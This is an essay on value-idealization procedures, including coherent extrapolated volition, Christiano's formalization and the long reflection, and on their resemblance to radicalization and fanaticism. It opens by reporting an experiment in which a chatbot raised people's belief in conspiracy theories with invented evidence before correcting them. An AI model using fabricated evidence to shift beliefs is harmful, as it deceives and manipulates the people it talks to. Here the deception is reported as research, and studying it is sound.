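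The researchers also corrected the false claims afterwards. One man was 49 percent sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. His certainty rose to 99 percent after a chatbot argued for the idea with invented evidence, then fell to 10 percent after a second conversation corrected that evidence. On average, participants in the first experiment who heard arguments for a theory ended up believing it about 6 points less than they had at the start.

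These people had held their new belief for only a few minutes, and they learned immediately afterward that the chatbot had deceived them. A recruit who accepts a doctrine from friends may hold it for years before anyone goes through the evidence with him, and by then he may have told other people that it is true.

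## How idealization procedures are meant to improve values

After the chatbot corrected the man who worried about chemical spraying, most people would trust him more, because he knew more. Idealization procedures apply the same idea to values, but their designers disagree about what would improve a person's thinking.

### Fitting principles to judgments

John Rawls described the best-known method, reflective equilibrium, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Anyone can start on it today:

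1. Collect your considered judgments. These are moral judgments you feel sure of and made while calm, with nothing to gain from the answer. That slavery is unjust might be one.
2. Look for general principles that would explain them.
3. Where a principle and a judgment conflict, revise whichever seems less credible on reflection.
4. Repeat until they fit.

The more demanding version of reflective equilibrium also involves considering rival principles and the philosophical arguments for them. Rawls doubted that anyone could finish this task, but thought people could get closer. Any judgment can be revised, but the method has to start from the judgments a person already has. The philosopher Richard Brandt complained that it only reshuffles people's moral prejudices.

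### Testing desires against facts

Brandt's alternative, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), was "cognitive psychotherapy". He thought people acquire many desires through conditioning. A man might want a prestigious career only because his parents praised him whenever he mentioned it. To test the desire, he should call the relevant facts to mind vividly and repeatedly, at times when they could affect it. Brandt considered the desire rational if it survived this process and irrational if it faded.

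Brandt wanted only the facts to influence the result, so he ruled out the prestige of a teacher, rewards and punishments, evaluative language and artificially induced moods. He also accepted the awkward consequence that a desire acquired very early might survive any number of repetitions of the facts and would then count as rational.

Peter Railton (1986) asked what a fully informed version of a person would want for the actual person. The two can have different needs, since someone who knows everything doesn't need a map. In Railton's example, a traveller called Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, not knowing that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. A version of Lonnie who knew this and reasoned without error would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead.

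### Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition

Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* lists reflective equilibrium and Railton's adviser among the closest academic relatives of Eliezer Yudkowsky's proposal. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, begins with a case as simple as Lonnie's. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who wants to help him should not just hand him box A. Yudkowsky then extends the idea to what humanity would want a very powerful AI to do, if several things were true of us:

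- *We knew more.* Fred would ask for box B.
- *We thought faster.* Yudkowsky includes thinking better as well as for longer. With another week's thought, someone might find a much simpler way to get what he wants.
- *We were more the people we wished we were.* Suppose Fred says he wants to kill Steve to protect others, but really just hates him. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to outgrow it. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the procedure disregards it.
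- *We had grown up farther together.* The AI must predict how people would influence each other, because someone who made all her decisions in a padded cell would miss the social forces that make people kinder.

The AI would predict all this from models of people's minds and act only where their improved wishes agreed. It would weigh how strong and clear each preference was, so a weak and confused preference of 60 percent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10 percent.

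Yudkowsky names three things that can make a prediction of a person's improved wishes less trustworthy. "Spread" means the wishes are hard to predict, "muddle" means they contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain them to the person as she is now. He wanted the AI to need much less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, though he was rethinking the exact rules as he wrote.

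Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, recommend theories based on ideal preferences as a promising basis for machine ethics because human values are complex and hard to specify.

Yudkowsky wrote that the result would have no moral authority, and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. The theory on Arbital is more ambitious, because it equates what is right, as a given person uses the word, with the result of extrapolating that person's mind.

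### Longer deliberation, simulated and real

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2012) proposed leaving most of the philosophical work to a simulated person. His procedure defines one human mind mathematically, places it in a hypothetical setting with vast computing power, and adopts whatever values it eventually settles on. The simulated person could invent a better method of reflection first, or create others to argue with. Christiano claimed only that this was the first precise goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences, and he did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI.

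*Implementing our considered judgment* describes a related method that seems to need only a few days. A person works on a question with ordinary tools and an oracle, which immediately tells her what she would conclude about any other question using the same process. If she asks ten questions, and the imagined version of her who answers each one asks ten more, her conclusion draws on 111 efforts of a few days each (1 + 10 + 100).

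The long reflection would involve real people. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes that humanity first make itself safe from extinction and similar catastrophes, then work out what kind of future would be best, and only then pursue it. He hopes people would find the true answer if moral questions have one, or otherwise the answer they would converge on. If they can't converge, he would look for the best compromise between the remaining views. Humanity could act before finishing the reflection, but it should be confident enough about the general direction before each irreversible step. In a 2018 interview, his colleague William MacAskill imagined perhaps ten billion people working on the question for 10,000 years.

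| Procedure | Who reflects | With what information | In whose company | For how long | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflective equilibrium | Any person | Her own judgments, rival principles and the arguments for them | Alone or in discussion | No limit | Principles and judgments fit |
| Cognitive psychotherapy | One person | The science of the day and public evidence | Nobody who exerts pressure | As many repetitions as it takes | The desires that remain have survived the facts |
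| Informed adviser | An improved version of the person | Everything about himself and his situation | Not specified | Not specified | The adviser's wishes for the real person |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Models of everyone alive | Whatever the AI knows | One another | Perhaps decades of simulated growth | Strong, clear agreement |
| Christiano's formalization | One simulated person | Whatever he can compute | Anyone he chooses to simulate | No limit | The values he settles on |
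| Long reflection | Humanity | All human knowledge, as it grows | Everyone | Perhaps thousands of years | Truth, convergence or a good compromise |

MacAskill has since become less hopeful about convergence. In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), he and Fin Moorhouse doubt that most people would both arrive at the right values and be motivated to act on them, and they put more hope in bargaining between groups that still disagree. *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), a guest post by Bentham's Bulldog for MacAskill's research organization, Forethought, argues for giving most high-stakes decisions to AIs that sometimes change their priorities in response to moral arguments, rather than locking in the values people have now.

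### Whether anyone could be fully informed

David Velleman (1988) objected that Brandt's test has no single result, because there are many vivid ways to present the same facts. Suppose a patient is deciding whether to have an operation. A film of the surgeon's first incision might put her off, while a film of former patients out walking might encourage her. Both films are accurate, but showing her both would not settle the matter, since her reaction could depend on which she saw last or how long each was.

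David Sobel (1994) doubted that an adviser like Railton's could compare all the lives a person might lead. To judge them fairly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside, and what some lives are like depends on not knowing the others. A woman who has spent her life in an Amish village experiences it differently from a visitor who remembers Paris and Tokyo. The adviser might live each life in turn, forget it, and recover all the memories at the end, but he would then be judging the village as someone who remembers Paris. Sobel also suggested that such an adviser might see an ordinary human life as we would see life after severe brain damage, and think his real self would be better off dead.

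Connie Rosati (1995) added that what people get from information depends on their character. A cautious person and a reckless one can know the same facts about mountaineering and interpret them differently. An adviser who could fully appreciate both outlooks would no longer have either character, so it is unclear why the cautious person should accept his advice as expressing her own values.

A defender can reply that most good advice requires far less than full information. Lonnie needs one fact, and a student choosing between two careers can learn a good deal by talking to people in both. That is a good reason to consult better-informed people, including one's imagined future self. But it does not defend the claim that a person's good *is* whatever a fully informed version of her would choose for her, because Sobel and Rosati have given strong reasons to doubt that such a version is possible.

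### Carlsmith on circularity and divergence

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith finds a problem that would remain even if full information were possible. Suppose a novel contains no false statements or bad arguments but regularly turns altruists into egoists, and an altruist learns that it would do the same to her. Whether egoism or altruism is right for her then depends on whether her idealized self has read the novel. Once she has read it, she will say that it opened her eyes, but, as with a convert, her saying so does not settle which values are right for her.

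Someone therefore has to decide which procedure is right, and Carlsmith finds problems with each way of deciding. If the procedure simply gives a person all the facts, she still has to choose between her conflicting values, and her choice may depend on the order in which she learned the facts. If her present self chooses the procedure, she may choose badly. Some people would choose one that locks in their current beliefs before they learn much. If her idealized self chooses, the reasoning is circular, and nearly any procedure could pass. A person brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would approve of the brainwashing because it led her to pursue paperclips.

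Yudkowsky answered the charge of circularity. He agreed that it makes no sense to ask what definition of wisdom you would choose if you were wiser, because the question gives you nowhere to start. But he argued that you can ask what you would choose if you knew more and thought faster, and then let that improved self decide what to improve next. This avoids the circle but does not guarantee a single result, because the first step affects all the later ones. Yudkowsky conceded that different starting definitions might lead to different endpoints, each optimal by its own standard, and said he would accept that as long as they were all good places to live.

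Arbital addresses cases like the novel by distinguishing valid arguments from things that "merely change our minds", such as a spinning pattern of pixels that hacks the viewer's brain. We are supposed to tell them apart using standards we would endorse. That works well for the pixels, which nearly everyone would reject, but less well for the novel, because people could reasonably disagree about whether reading it counts as learning something.

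Other replies accept some disagreement between procedures. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* suggests that an AI should prevent extinction if nearly everyone's improved self would want that, but should not interfere with pizza toppings if those selves disagree about them. Carlsmith thinks that hardly any plausible version of himself would want to torture cats, and that he could learn something from this agreement even if they disagreed about much else. He concludes that idealized selves are best treated as advisers. A person can learn a lot from imagining what they would say, but she still has to decide how far to trust them.

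### Yudkowsky's safeguards

Yudkowsky planned for the possibility that his procedure would go wrong. If people's improved wishes turned out too chaotic to predict, the AI was to stop visibly rather than guess. Before the system became irreversible, the programmers could appoint a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. The programmers could switch the system off but not steer it. If the first version failed, they could try another, but no more than about three in all, because programmers who kept trying until they liked the answer would be choosing it themselves.

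The Last Judge could block moral progress if he rejects whatever shocks him, since many Americans of 1800 would have been appalled by the America of 2000, partly because of changes that were improvements. But if he accepts every sophisticated justification, he provides no protection. Yudkowsky admitted that if he wrote down ten such dilemmas, he would not get all ten right, and that if most people turned out to be selfish even after idealization, they might vote to exclude the rest. He refused to prevent this by writing a list of rights into the system, because he expected to get some of the rights wrong.

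A small minority could do great damage under some ways of combining people's values. In one model, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, a randomly chosen person decides everything. Suppose 1 percent of people want to create a hell for everyone else that is 100 times as bad as the others' preferred future is good. If the others' future is worth 1 to them, the expected value to them of failing to agree is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. They would do better to accept a future worth 0 to them, so the 1 percent could demand almost everything. In a 2023 note on Arbital, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with this objection and agrees that it rules out that fallback. The same page advises against using coherent extrapolated volition for the first advanced AI anyone builds, because it is too hard to get right.

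Yudkowsky set a stricter limit for people who try to help each other without such a machine. He argued that people are bad at predicting one another's improved wishes and too inclined to interfere in others' lives "for their own good". If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, then on this view his friend should not take the matter further.

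## Which features of these procedures resemble radicalizing conditions

Designers of idealization procedures want to take people much further than Yudkowsky would let a friend take Fred. Some of the conditions they propose also occur in movements that radicalize their members.

Some of these parallels appear in published work. Carlsmith compares idealization with brainwashing. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* warns that a fanatic's ideal self may be even more zealous than he is. *Decoupling deliberation from competition* concerns a proposal to let AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people think in peace, and the discussion of it covers whether groups protected in this way might go wrong permanently. In the table, "inference" marks a parallel that rests on the psychological evidence alone.

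| Feature | Similar condition in extremist groups | Evidence that it harms judgment | Where it occurs | Who drew the parallel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seclusion from outsiders | Communes that cut members' outside ties | Moderate: people with weaker outside ties were more likely to join, but nobody assigned the ties at random | Christiano's formalization | Yudkowsky, about solitary reflection |
| One curated source of information | A teacher who chooses what followers read | Strong for short-term changes of opinion, weak for lasting extremism | Coherent extrapolated volition | Inference |
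| Long reasoning without practical feedback | Day-long discussions of members' psychology | Weak: mostly interviews with ten people | Christiano's formalization; parts of a long reflection | Partly the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition* |
| Closer bonds among those who reflect | Friendships inside the group | Moderate: bonds often come before belief, but like-minded people also seek each other out | Coherent extrapolated volition; possibly a long reflection | Inference |
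| An ideal self to live up to | The role of hero or martyr | Weak: wanting significance goes with extremism, but that is a different wish | Coherent extrapolated volition | *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* |
| Pressure for coherence | One scheme that explains everything | Weak: the need for closure barely predicts radical attitudes | Reflective equilibrium; coherent extrapolated volition | Inference |
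| Irreversible steps | Giving up a job, a home or a family | Good evidence that people persist with bad choices, weak evidence that they come to believe in them | Coherent extrapolated volition, once it is running | Inference |
| Success judged by the reflector's own endorsement | Converts' approval of their conversion | Strong evidence that approval is a poor test, none that it does harm by itself | Most of them, Christiano's formalization most directly | Carlsmith |

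### The closest resemblances

The feature with the best evidence is curated information. Chatbots quickly moved people's beliefs towards or away from the truth, and could mislead them even with accurate claims. In coherent extrapolated volition, one AI would supply everything that its models of people learn. Even an honest AI would have to show Velleman's patient one of the two films first. A recruiter chooses the order that will win a convert, but an AI without that aim might still push everyone the same way by accident, leaving no disagreement to reveal the problem.

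Yudkowsky included other people's influence because he thought it helps make people kinder. It often does, but friendship also drew people into the Unification Church and jihadist cells, so people seem to move towards whatever those around them believe. He allowed the AI to leave out some social influences, such as the most appealing trash-talk television. But then someone has to decide which influences are good for people, and that selection makes the information more curated.

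Members of a close group may also compete to prove their commitment. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* describes "purity spirals", in which people take ever more extreme positions until moderation looks like treason. People who met to reflect might instead compete over moral seriousness, and admire whoever accepted the most demanding conclusion. This is an inference, but the rationalists' admiration for people who take ideas seriously suggests how such competition could start.

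The lack of practical feedback is harder to assess. Brennan's healthier groups wrote software, which either runs or crashes. Someone who decides that equality matters more than liberty gets no such test. If the lack of a test were enough to ruin moral thinking, it would have ruined the arguments against slavery too. But abolitionists could ask people who had escaped from slavery what it was like, and some changed their minds about particular policies when they saw the results. Christiano's simulated person would have nobody to ask except people he had created himself.

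In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, one participant describes the most pessimistic view of such isolation, in which every group would go wrong if left alone, so people would have to keep splitting groups up and selecting among them. The participant sees little empirical support for widespread permanent backsliding. The evidence from high-control groups is inconclusive, because members usually left or outsiders intervened before anyone could see whether the group would correct itself. Selection also favours groups that are good at surviving, such as strict churches, whether or not their doctrine is true.

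Pressure for coherence is dangerous mainly when a person has to choose what to give up. Suppose a woman holds ten firm moral judgments and finds a principle that explains nine of them but conflicts with the tenth, that she must not kill an innocent person. She can restore coherence by dropping that judgment or by limiting the principle, and reflective equilibrium permits either. Ikuo Hayashi faced such a choice on the Tokyo subway, where he wavered and then followed the doctrine. Carlsmith asks why coherence should be able to eliminate a person's other values when it could be one value among many.

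### Where the resemblance breaks down

Some differences between idealization and radicalization exist only because a philosopher stipulates them. These stipulations help describe an ideal process, but they can't protect anyone until someone finds a way to put them into practice.

Nobody in Railton's or Christiano's thought experiment is trying to lead the person to a particular answer. In practice, someone has to choose the person's information and companions, and whoever does so will have opinions. An institution could give the job to people who gain nothing from the result. This would help but not be enough, since some circles of friends have become militant without a recruiter.

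Threats to status would be harder to remove. *Wei Dai's Shortform* claims that the vast majority of people don't care about working out what they should value through careful philosophical reasoning, and play status games instead. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself that starts out wanting status as much as he does, but exists outside society and can't win ordinary status there. Real participants in a long reflection would have careers and reputations to protect. Secure incomes and anonymous publication could lower the stakes, but people would still want their own side to win.

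A simulated person doesn't lose a job or sell a house while she reflects, so she has no new sacrifices of that kind to justify, but she remembers the old ones. A simulation of Charles Laughead made in early 1955 would remember losing his job over the flying saucers, and deleting that memory would leave him with less information instead of more. The time spent reflecting also becomes something to justify. After a thousand years, people might be reluctant to admit that they had wasted the first two hundred. The operators of a simulation could restart it from its original state, which a society cannot do.

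True information is also partly a stipulation. People can check many facts, but nobody could certify everything that a fully informed person would learn.

Access to critics is probably the easiest difference from radicalizing conditions to build in, and a long reflection that includes everyone already has it. In coherent extrapolated volition, the critics would exist only inside the AI's models. Yudkowsky thought the AI would hurt people by arguing with them or even showing its reasoning, because they should work out their own philosophies. Someone who disliked the result would have no argument to check. He also called it silly and dangerous to argue with one's own extrapolated volition, since one would be "rationalizing counterarguments against a good answer", but that is true only if the answer is good. Aum's renunciates had a similar reason to keep their doubts to themselves, although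 Asahara claimed an authority over his followers that Yudkowsky denied to his AI.

Finally, a simulated person could go through the process many times, restarting from the same state with different companions. An actual convert changes his mind among whichever people he happens to meet, and never learns what he would have believed among others. Real people could come closest to this by having separate groups consider a question without contact, but each group would contain different people.

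### One person with two sets of companions

Suppose Anna wants to save an old forest and is unsure whether it would be justified to sabotage the loggers' machines, since doing so could injure someone. Twelve equally strong considerations bear on the question. Six would each double the odds she gives to sabotage being justified, and six would each halve them. If she heard all twelve, she would end where she began, at 50 percent.

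In the first run, she spends a year among people who already favour sabotage. They tell her five of the six considerations in favour and one of the six against, all true. Her odds rise to 16 to 1, or about 94 percent. In the second run, she starts from the same state and spends the year with able critics, including a forester, a logger who was once injured by sabotage, and a campaigner who shares her cause. They raise all six considerations against sabotage and, in answering her, discuss four in favour. Her odds fall to 1 to 4, or 20 percent.

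Anna endorses the outcome both times. After the first year, she says she used to be squeamish and has learned what is at stake. After the second, she says she used to be angry and has learned who gets hurt. The first Anna would say the second had let people wear her down, and the second would say the first had been swept along. Both outcomes pass if the test is her own approval, but her two views of the same act of sabotage can't both be right.

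Other tests might separate them. One is to ask each version of Anna for the best case against her own view. After the first year she knows one of the six considerations on the other side, and after the second she knows four. Another is to tell each version what she had missed. If she weighed it as she had weighed the rest, she would return to 50 percent in both cases. But if her companions in the first run had taught her that critics work for the logging company, she would stay near 94 percent, which would show that her view depended on something besides the considerations.

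Carlsmith discusses one test, which is whether the same process would have persuaded Anna of any view. If a year among opponents of sabotage would have made her an equally firm opponent, the outcome depends more on her companions than on the merits of the case. But Carlsmith points out that people come to love whichever town they grow up in, and few would call that brainwashing. The test would also miss manipulation that works for only one message.

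One of Yudkowsky's thought experiments suggests a better test. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and are unusually afraid of making a mistake. They ask what advice would keep even an atheist American Jew with the same job from ruining the future of Islam. Telling him to obey the Qur'an would be useless because he never would. They need advice general enough to rescue someone from errors he can't see, and then they should follow it themselves.

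Anna could ask what she would want for a logger who was unsure whether to attack protesters. She would not want him to spend a year among men who already favoured attacking them, and she would be glad if he met able critics of the idea. By this standard her own second year was the better process, and she can see that before knowing whether sabotage is right. Yudkowsky was arguing about how to design an AI, so applying his test to Anna's case is an inference.

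A better process can still give a worse answer. An American abolitionist who spent a year among the best defenders of slavery might have come home less certain that it was wrong. Anna's example also assumes that the considerations have fixed weights. If a value is correct only because a person would arrive at it on reflection, the tests can still show that Anna missed something or distrusted people for no reason, but they can't show how much weight she should have given to the loggers' safety.

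### What the safeguards would miss

Independent runs would catch accidents, such as an unlucky choice of companions, but not a flaw that all the runs share. Suppose that each run has a 30 percent chance of ending badly. If their failures are unrelated, a majority of five runs will fail about 16 percent of the time. Now suppose instead that there is a 20 percent chance of a flaw that ruins every run, and that each run otherwise fails 12.5 percent of the time. A single run still fails 30 percent of the time, but a majority of five will now fail about 21 percent of the time, and adding more runs cannot bring that below 20 percent.

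Yudkowsky worried that if the AI has to use models too simple to be conscious, they might distort everyone's reflection in the same direction. The oracle method has a related weakness, because it relies on one person, who brings the same blind spots to every question. Agreement between runs is therefore reassuring only if the runs differed in the things that might have gone wrong, though disagreement is still a useful warning.

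Standing critics help only if people listen to them. Al-Muhajiroun's members heard critics all the time, and Brent Dill could have offered his followers a critic at any time, since he chose whom to send. An outside body should therefore appoint the critics, and the people reflecting should have to answer them.

Carlsmith imagines copies of himself supervising an explorer who tries a risky idea. The copies might notice a change that the explorer could not, but they would share his original weaknesses, and an idea that converted him could convert them when he explained it. A lie detector that tested whether he had found a dangerous idea would not help either, because a sincere convert would truthfully say that he had found an insight. More supervision raises the same difficulty. If ten copies spend a thousand years checking each step, Carlsmith asks why there should not be a hundred copies,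 or another group to check the first.

A right of exit protects people who notice that something is wrong, provided they lose less by leaving than people did at Leverage. A fund for leavers and regular time away would make the right easier to use. Exit can also make matters worse for those who stay, because doubters tend to leave first and those who remain then hear fewer objections. Nobody could opt out of an AI that acted for the whole of humanity. Yudkowsky considered giving each person a separate extrapolation but rejected it as a starting point, because it would make the programmers' first rules for how people affect one another permanent. He argued that a collective system could later give way to individual ones, but not the other way round.

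Requiring the earlier self's approval would prevent some disasters. A recruit shown a film of himself committing murder five years later might refuse to attend the first meeting. But an earlier self can also veto real improvements, as many Americans of 1800 would have done. Asking for approval one step at a time makes the changes easier to accept but weakens the protection. If each version of a person accepts a turn of one degree, after ninety approvals the last version will face at a right angle to the first. Aum raised its demands in much the same way. The original person should therefore be consulted again at intervals, even though she may no longer understand what she is judging.

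Yudkowsky held recommendations to a stricter standard than warnings, which partly deals with that problem. Suppose our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely for reasons we can't understand. He thought this gave us little reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. The rule limits the harm that a strange new value can do, but it would not stop a future self from issuing a mistaken warning, such as one against tolerating heretics.

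A delay before acting gives a temporary state time to pass. Someone who wants revenge after a humiliation may feel differently in a month, and anyone who waits can hear more of the other side. But any harm the person hoped to prevent continues in the meantime. Delay also does little if the person's surroundings stay the same. If Aum had made its members wait a year before carrying out an order to kill, most of them would have spent that year in the commune with the people who gave the order. A waiting period would protect them better if they had to spend it elsewhere.

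## Whether a fanatic's values would survive idealization

Critics, delays and independent runs are meant to stop reflection from turning a reasonable person into a fanatic. What reflection would do to someone who was already a fanatic is a separate question, even if he had true information, able critics and all the time he needed. A member of Aum who spent a waiting period away from the commune, for example, might come back as committed as he left.

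### The case for expecting fanatics to change

Many fanatical values depend on factual claims. Al-Muhajiroun's students took risks partly because they thought God would otherwise send them to hell, and Aum's members obeyed an order to kill because they thought their guru could see karma. Someone who learned that such a claim was false would lose that reason to act. If most fanaticism is like this, a procedure that supplies the facts will remove most of it without anyone having to write a list of approved values.

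Eliezer Yudkowsky is the main author to rely on an argument of this kind. His easy case is Fred, who gives up his plan to kill Steve once he hates Steve less, and a harder one is the al-Qaeda programmers. According to the summary in *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, Yudkowsky suggested that terrorists would need a good deal of humility and moral caution to build an AI that reliably served their aims. They would therefore give it deep moral principles to work out instead of a list of commandments, and include the whole world in the process. Most of their fanaticism might then disappear.

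David Althaus and his co-authors, who wrote that summary, reply that a fanatical group could steal or adapt someone else's technology without becoming humble. Nazi Germany built rockets and the Soviet Union built nuclear weapons without becoming any more open-minded. This is a good answer to the claim that only humble people could build such an AI, but it leaves open whether fanatics would change their values if they knew more.

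### How a fanatic might keep his values

Althaus first raised the problem in a short note, *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*. The note and the later essay describe three ways a fanatic's values could survive idealization.

A fanatic may refuse to reflect. Fanatical ideologies usually forbid questioning and treat doubters as evil. Many people who are not fanatics also refuse to let evidence change some of their beliefs. Althaus and his co-authors cite surveys in which 30 percent of Americans said they would stick with their religious beliefs if science conflicted with them. More than half of Iranians and more than 90 percent of Pakistanis agreed that religion is always right in such a conflict. But people who say that evidence won't change their minds are sometimes wrong. In the chatbot experiments, conspiracy beliefs weakened even among participants who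 were unusually unwilling to revise their beliefs, although these participants had far less at stake than a fanatic does.

A fanatic may also endorse his existing values on reflection. Yudkowsky's procedure is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, and a fanatic may wish to be more devout. Althaus and his co-authors think that a fanatic wants most to be proved right, so he tries to change the world when it contradicts his beliefs. Their example is Yigal Amir, who assassinated the Israeli prime minister Yitzhak Rabin in 1995, apparently in part to make predictions in the Torah come true.

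Finally, he may use power to lock in his values before any reflection begins. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, expects some people to build an AI to promote their religion, "not to help me question it". In the interview that Althaus's note quotes, he adds that the problem would remain even if an AI did what its owner would have asked for with more information, because some people would still want to do terrible things.

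Althaus and his co-authors combine these worries in one imagined case. In 2040 the ruler of a theocracy, who has had thousands of people tortured and executed, obtains a superintelligent AI. He does not know that his life's work has been a series of pointless atrocities. They ask whether an AI acting in his interests would spare him from learning this and reshape the world to match his beliefs.

That is a strong reason not to give such a man an AI that protects his feelings, but a weaker reason to think he would keep his values if he were fully informed. Yudkowsky's AI only has to predict what the ruler would want if he knew the truth, so the real ruler never has to find out. The informed ruler might want to keep the truth from his real self, but he would have no obvious reason to want more people executed for a creed he knew to be false. The pain of admitting a mistake matters much more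 in a long reflection, where the man himself has to listen to the evidence and can walk out.

The order of the steps could also matter. If the AI first tells the ruler that his creed is false, he may no longer wish to be more zealous. If it first makes him as zealous as he wishes to be, he may dismiss the facts when it later presents them.

### Three kinds of fanatical value

Whether a value survives depends on what it rests on, and fanatics differ in this.

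| Kind of value | Example | Likely result of idealization |
|---|---|---|
| Depends on a false belief | Killing people to save them from bad karma | Disappears when the belief is corrected |
| Held for its own sake | Wanting wrongdoers to suffer because they deserve it | Survives new facts; may give way to the person's other values |
| Forbids its own examination | A creed that counts doubt as a sin | Depends on whether the procedure needs the person's consent |

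The hopeful argument is sound for values that depend on a false belief. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* mentions a hypothetical "Bayesian Nazi", who lacks absolute certainty and so could still change his mind. If he hates Jews only because he believes in a Jewish conspiracy, he should stop when he learns there is none. But real people often have several reasons. Suppose a man has five reasons for hating a group, all of them false, and a patient friend has a 90 percent chance of correcting each one. The friend has about a 59 percent chance of correcting all five (0.9⁵), which leaves a 41 percent chance that the man keeps at least one. A fully informed version of him would have none. If that version still hated the group, or quickly thought of a sixth reason, the hatred probably never depended on the reasons he gave.

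Facts have less effect on a value someone holds for its own sake. A man who thinks apostates deserve to burn may spare a suspect after learning that she isn't one, but he will still want to burn actual apostates. To give up that wish, he would have to care more about a conflicting value, such as compassion. Althaus's note makes a similar distinction among people with sadistic or psychopathic traits. Some dislike their cruel urges and would remove them if they could, while others endorse the urges and regard empathy as weakness. Idealization should remove the first group's cruelty but may well preserve the second group's.

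We can't always tell whether someone holds a value for its own sake. Althaus and his co-authors reject the idea that anyone deserves to suffer, partly because they think nobody has the kind of free will that deserving it would require. If they are right, and people who want revenge rely on a belief in that kind of free will, their wish for revenge depends on a false belief and might not survive idealization. But some philosophers think people can deserve punishment without that kind of freedom, and someone who agreed with them would have no mistake to correct.

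Joe Carlsmith's worry about human differences applies mainly to values of this kind. Yudkowsky had argued that the future will be worth little unless human values guide it. In a passage from *An even deeper atheism* that Althaus's note quotes, Carlsmith replies that human guidance cannot be enough, since some humans would presumably guide the future badly, and he suggests Stalin as an example. He asks "how different, exactly, are human hearts from each other?" and whether they would all end up in the same place even after reflection. He is confident that hardly any idealized version of himself would torture cats, but this doesn't answer the question, because those versions all start from one gentle person. Carlsmith leaves the question open, and nobody has evidence about what Stalin would have valued after centuries of hearing good arguments.

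The outcome is hardest to predict when a fanatic's values include a ban on questioning them. If the procedure needs his consent, it may never start, though Althaus and his co-authors suggest that some fanatics might agree if they were told that more knowledge can only vindicate someone who is truly right. If the procedure only predicts what he would think, his refusal cannot stop it. The ban may then prove to depend on a belief, such as that God punishes doubters, and he would drop the ban if he lost that belief. But he might also value loyalty to his creed whether or not it is true. This is close to the fanatic Paul Katsafanas describes, who would not know who he was without his sacred value. A better-informed version of such a man might still choose loyalty, or might have changed so much that the actual man would call him a traitor.

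### What 1,084 people said about eternal punishment

Althaus and his co-authors surveyed 3,082 adults in six countries to find out how many would endorse extreme punishment. They analysed the answers of the 1,084 people (35 percent) who passed two attention checks, gave a plausible age, said they had answered honestly and avoided badly inconsistent percentages.

Participants used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with three statements about creating eternal punishment. They also said how long the most evil people should feel unbearable pain, with options from "not at all" to "forever", and what percentage of all people deserve such pain forever. For each statement, the researchers counted only those who agreed with it (5 or higher), chose "forever" and gave a percentage of at least 1.

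| Statement | US, UK and Pakistan | China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey |
|---|---|---|
| If there is no hell, we should create one to punish all evil people forever | 11–14% | 19–25% |
| The world should have a system that causes deserving people unbearable pain forever | 8–11% | 19–24% |
| I would create such a system if I could | 7–11% | 16–23% |

Combining the questions lowered the numbers a great deal. In Pakistan, 51 percent agreed that we should create hell, 25 percent also chose "forever", and 10.5 percent met all three conditions. Requiring all three removes most people who clicked at random. If the question about duration had ten options, a random clicker would meet them all only about 4 percent of the time (3/7 × 1/10 × 0.99). But it does not remove people who wanted to condemn evil as strongly as the form allowed, and the researchers suspect that some participants read the questions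 quickly and in effect just answered "boo" to evil people.

The comparison between countries is less reliable. In Pakistan, only 13 percent of participants met the inclusion criteria. The British and American participants also came mainly from a different recruitment site than the others, so differences between the sites' users may explain part of the gap.

The statement about creating hell is still useful for testing the hopeful argument, because its premise is that hell does not exist. People who agreed with it were saying that they would want eternal punishment even if their religion was wrong about hell. Agreement was also common in China, where most people are atheists or agnostics. So losing a belief in hell might not remove the wish for it. But a believer could still imagine that God wants hell built, and others may support it only as a deterrent. Both would be relying on a belief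 that could be false.

The survey measured what people said in a few minutes, before any idealization. The neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky, whom Althaus and his co-authors quote, opens his book *Behave* with a detailed fantasy about torturing Hitler, but insists that he would never want to act on it. A survey might have reached him in either frame of mind. To learn about considered values, researchers would have to give people who endorse eternal punishment the best arguments against it, let them talk to others for weeks, and ask again. They could also ask people in advance what would change their minds. The existing answers still matter because, as the researchers point out, a powerful AI might one day easily carry out a person's wish, perhaps without asking him to reflect on it first.

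### Conquerors, power and fanatics

One reader objected in the comments on the essay that people commit atrocities without much ideology. The reader's example was the Mongols, who wanted an empire and did not consider their enemies evil, so eliminating fanaticism would prevent the next Hitler but not the next Genghis Khan. The reply was that fanaticism was a major driver of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, and that a mere conqueror would in principle be open to reflection, idealization and compromise.

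A conqueror who values power for its own sake may be open to reflection and still not change, because he has no false belief for idealization to correct. Althaus makes a stronger point about compromise in an exchange below his earlier note, where he argues that altruists could pay selfish people to use less harmful methods but would find it much harder to bargain with someone who wants the suffering itself.

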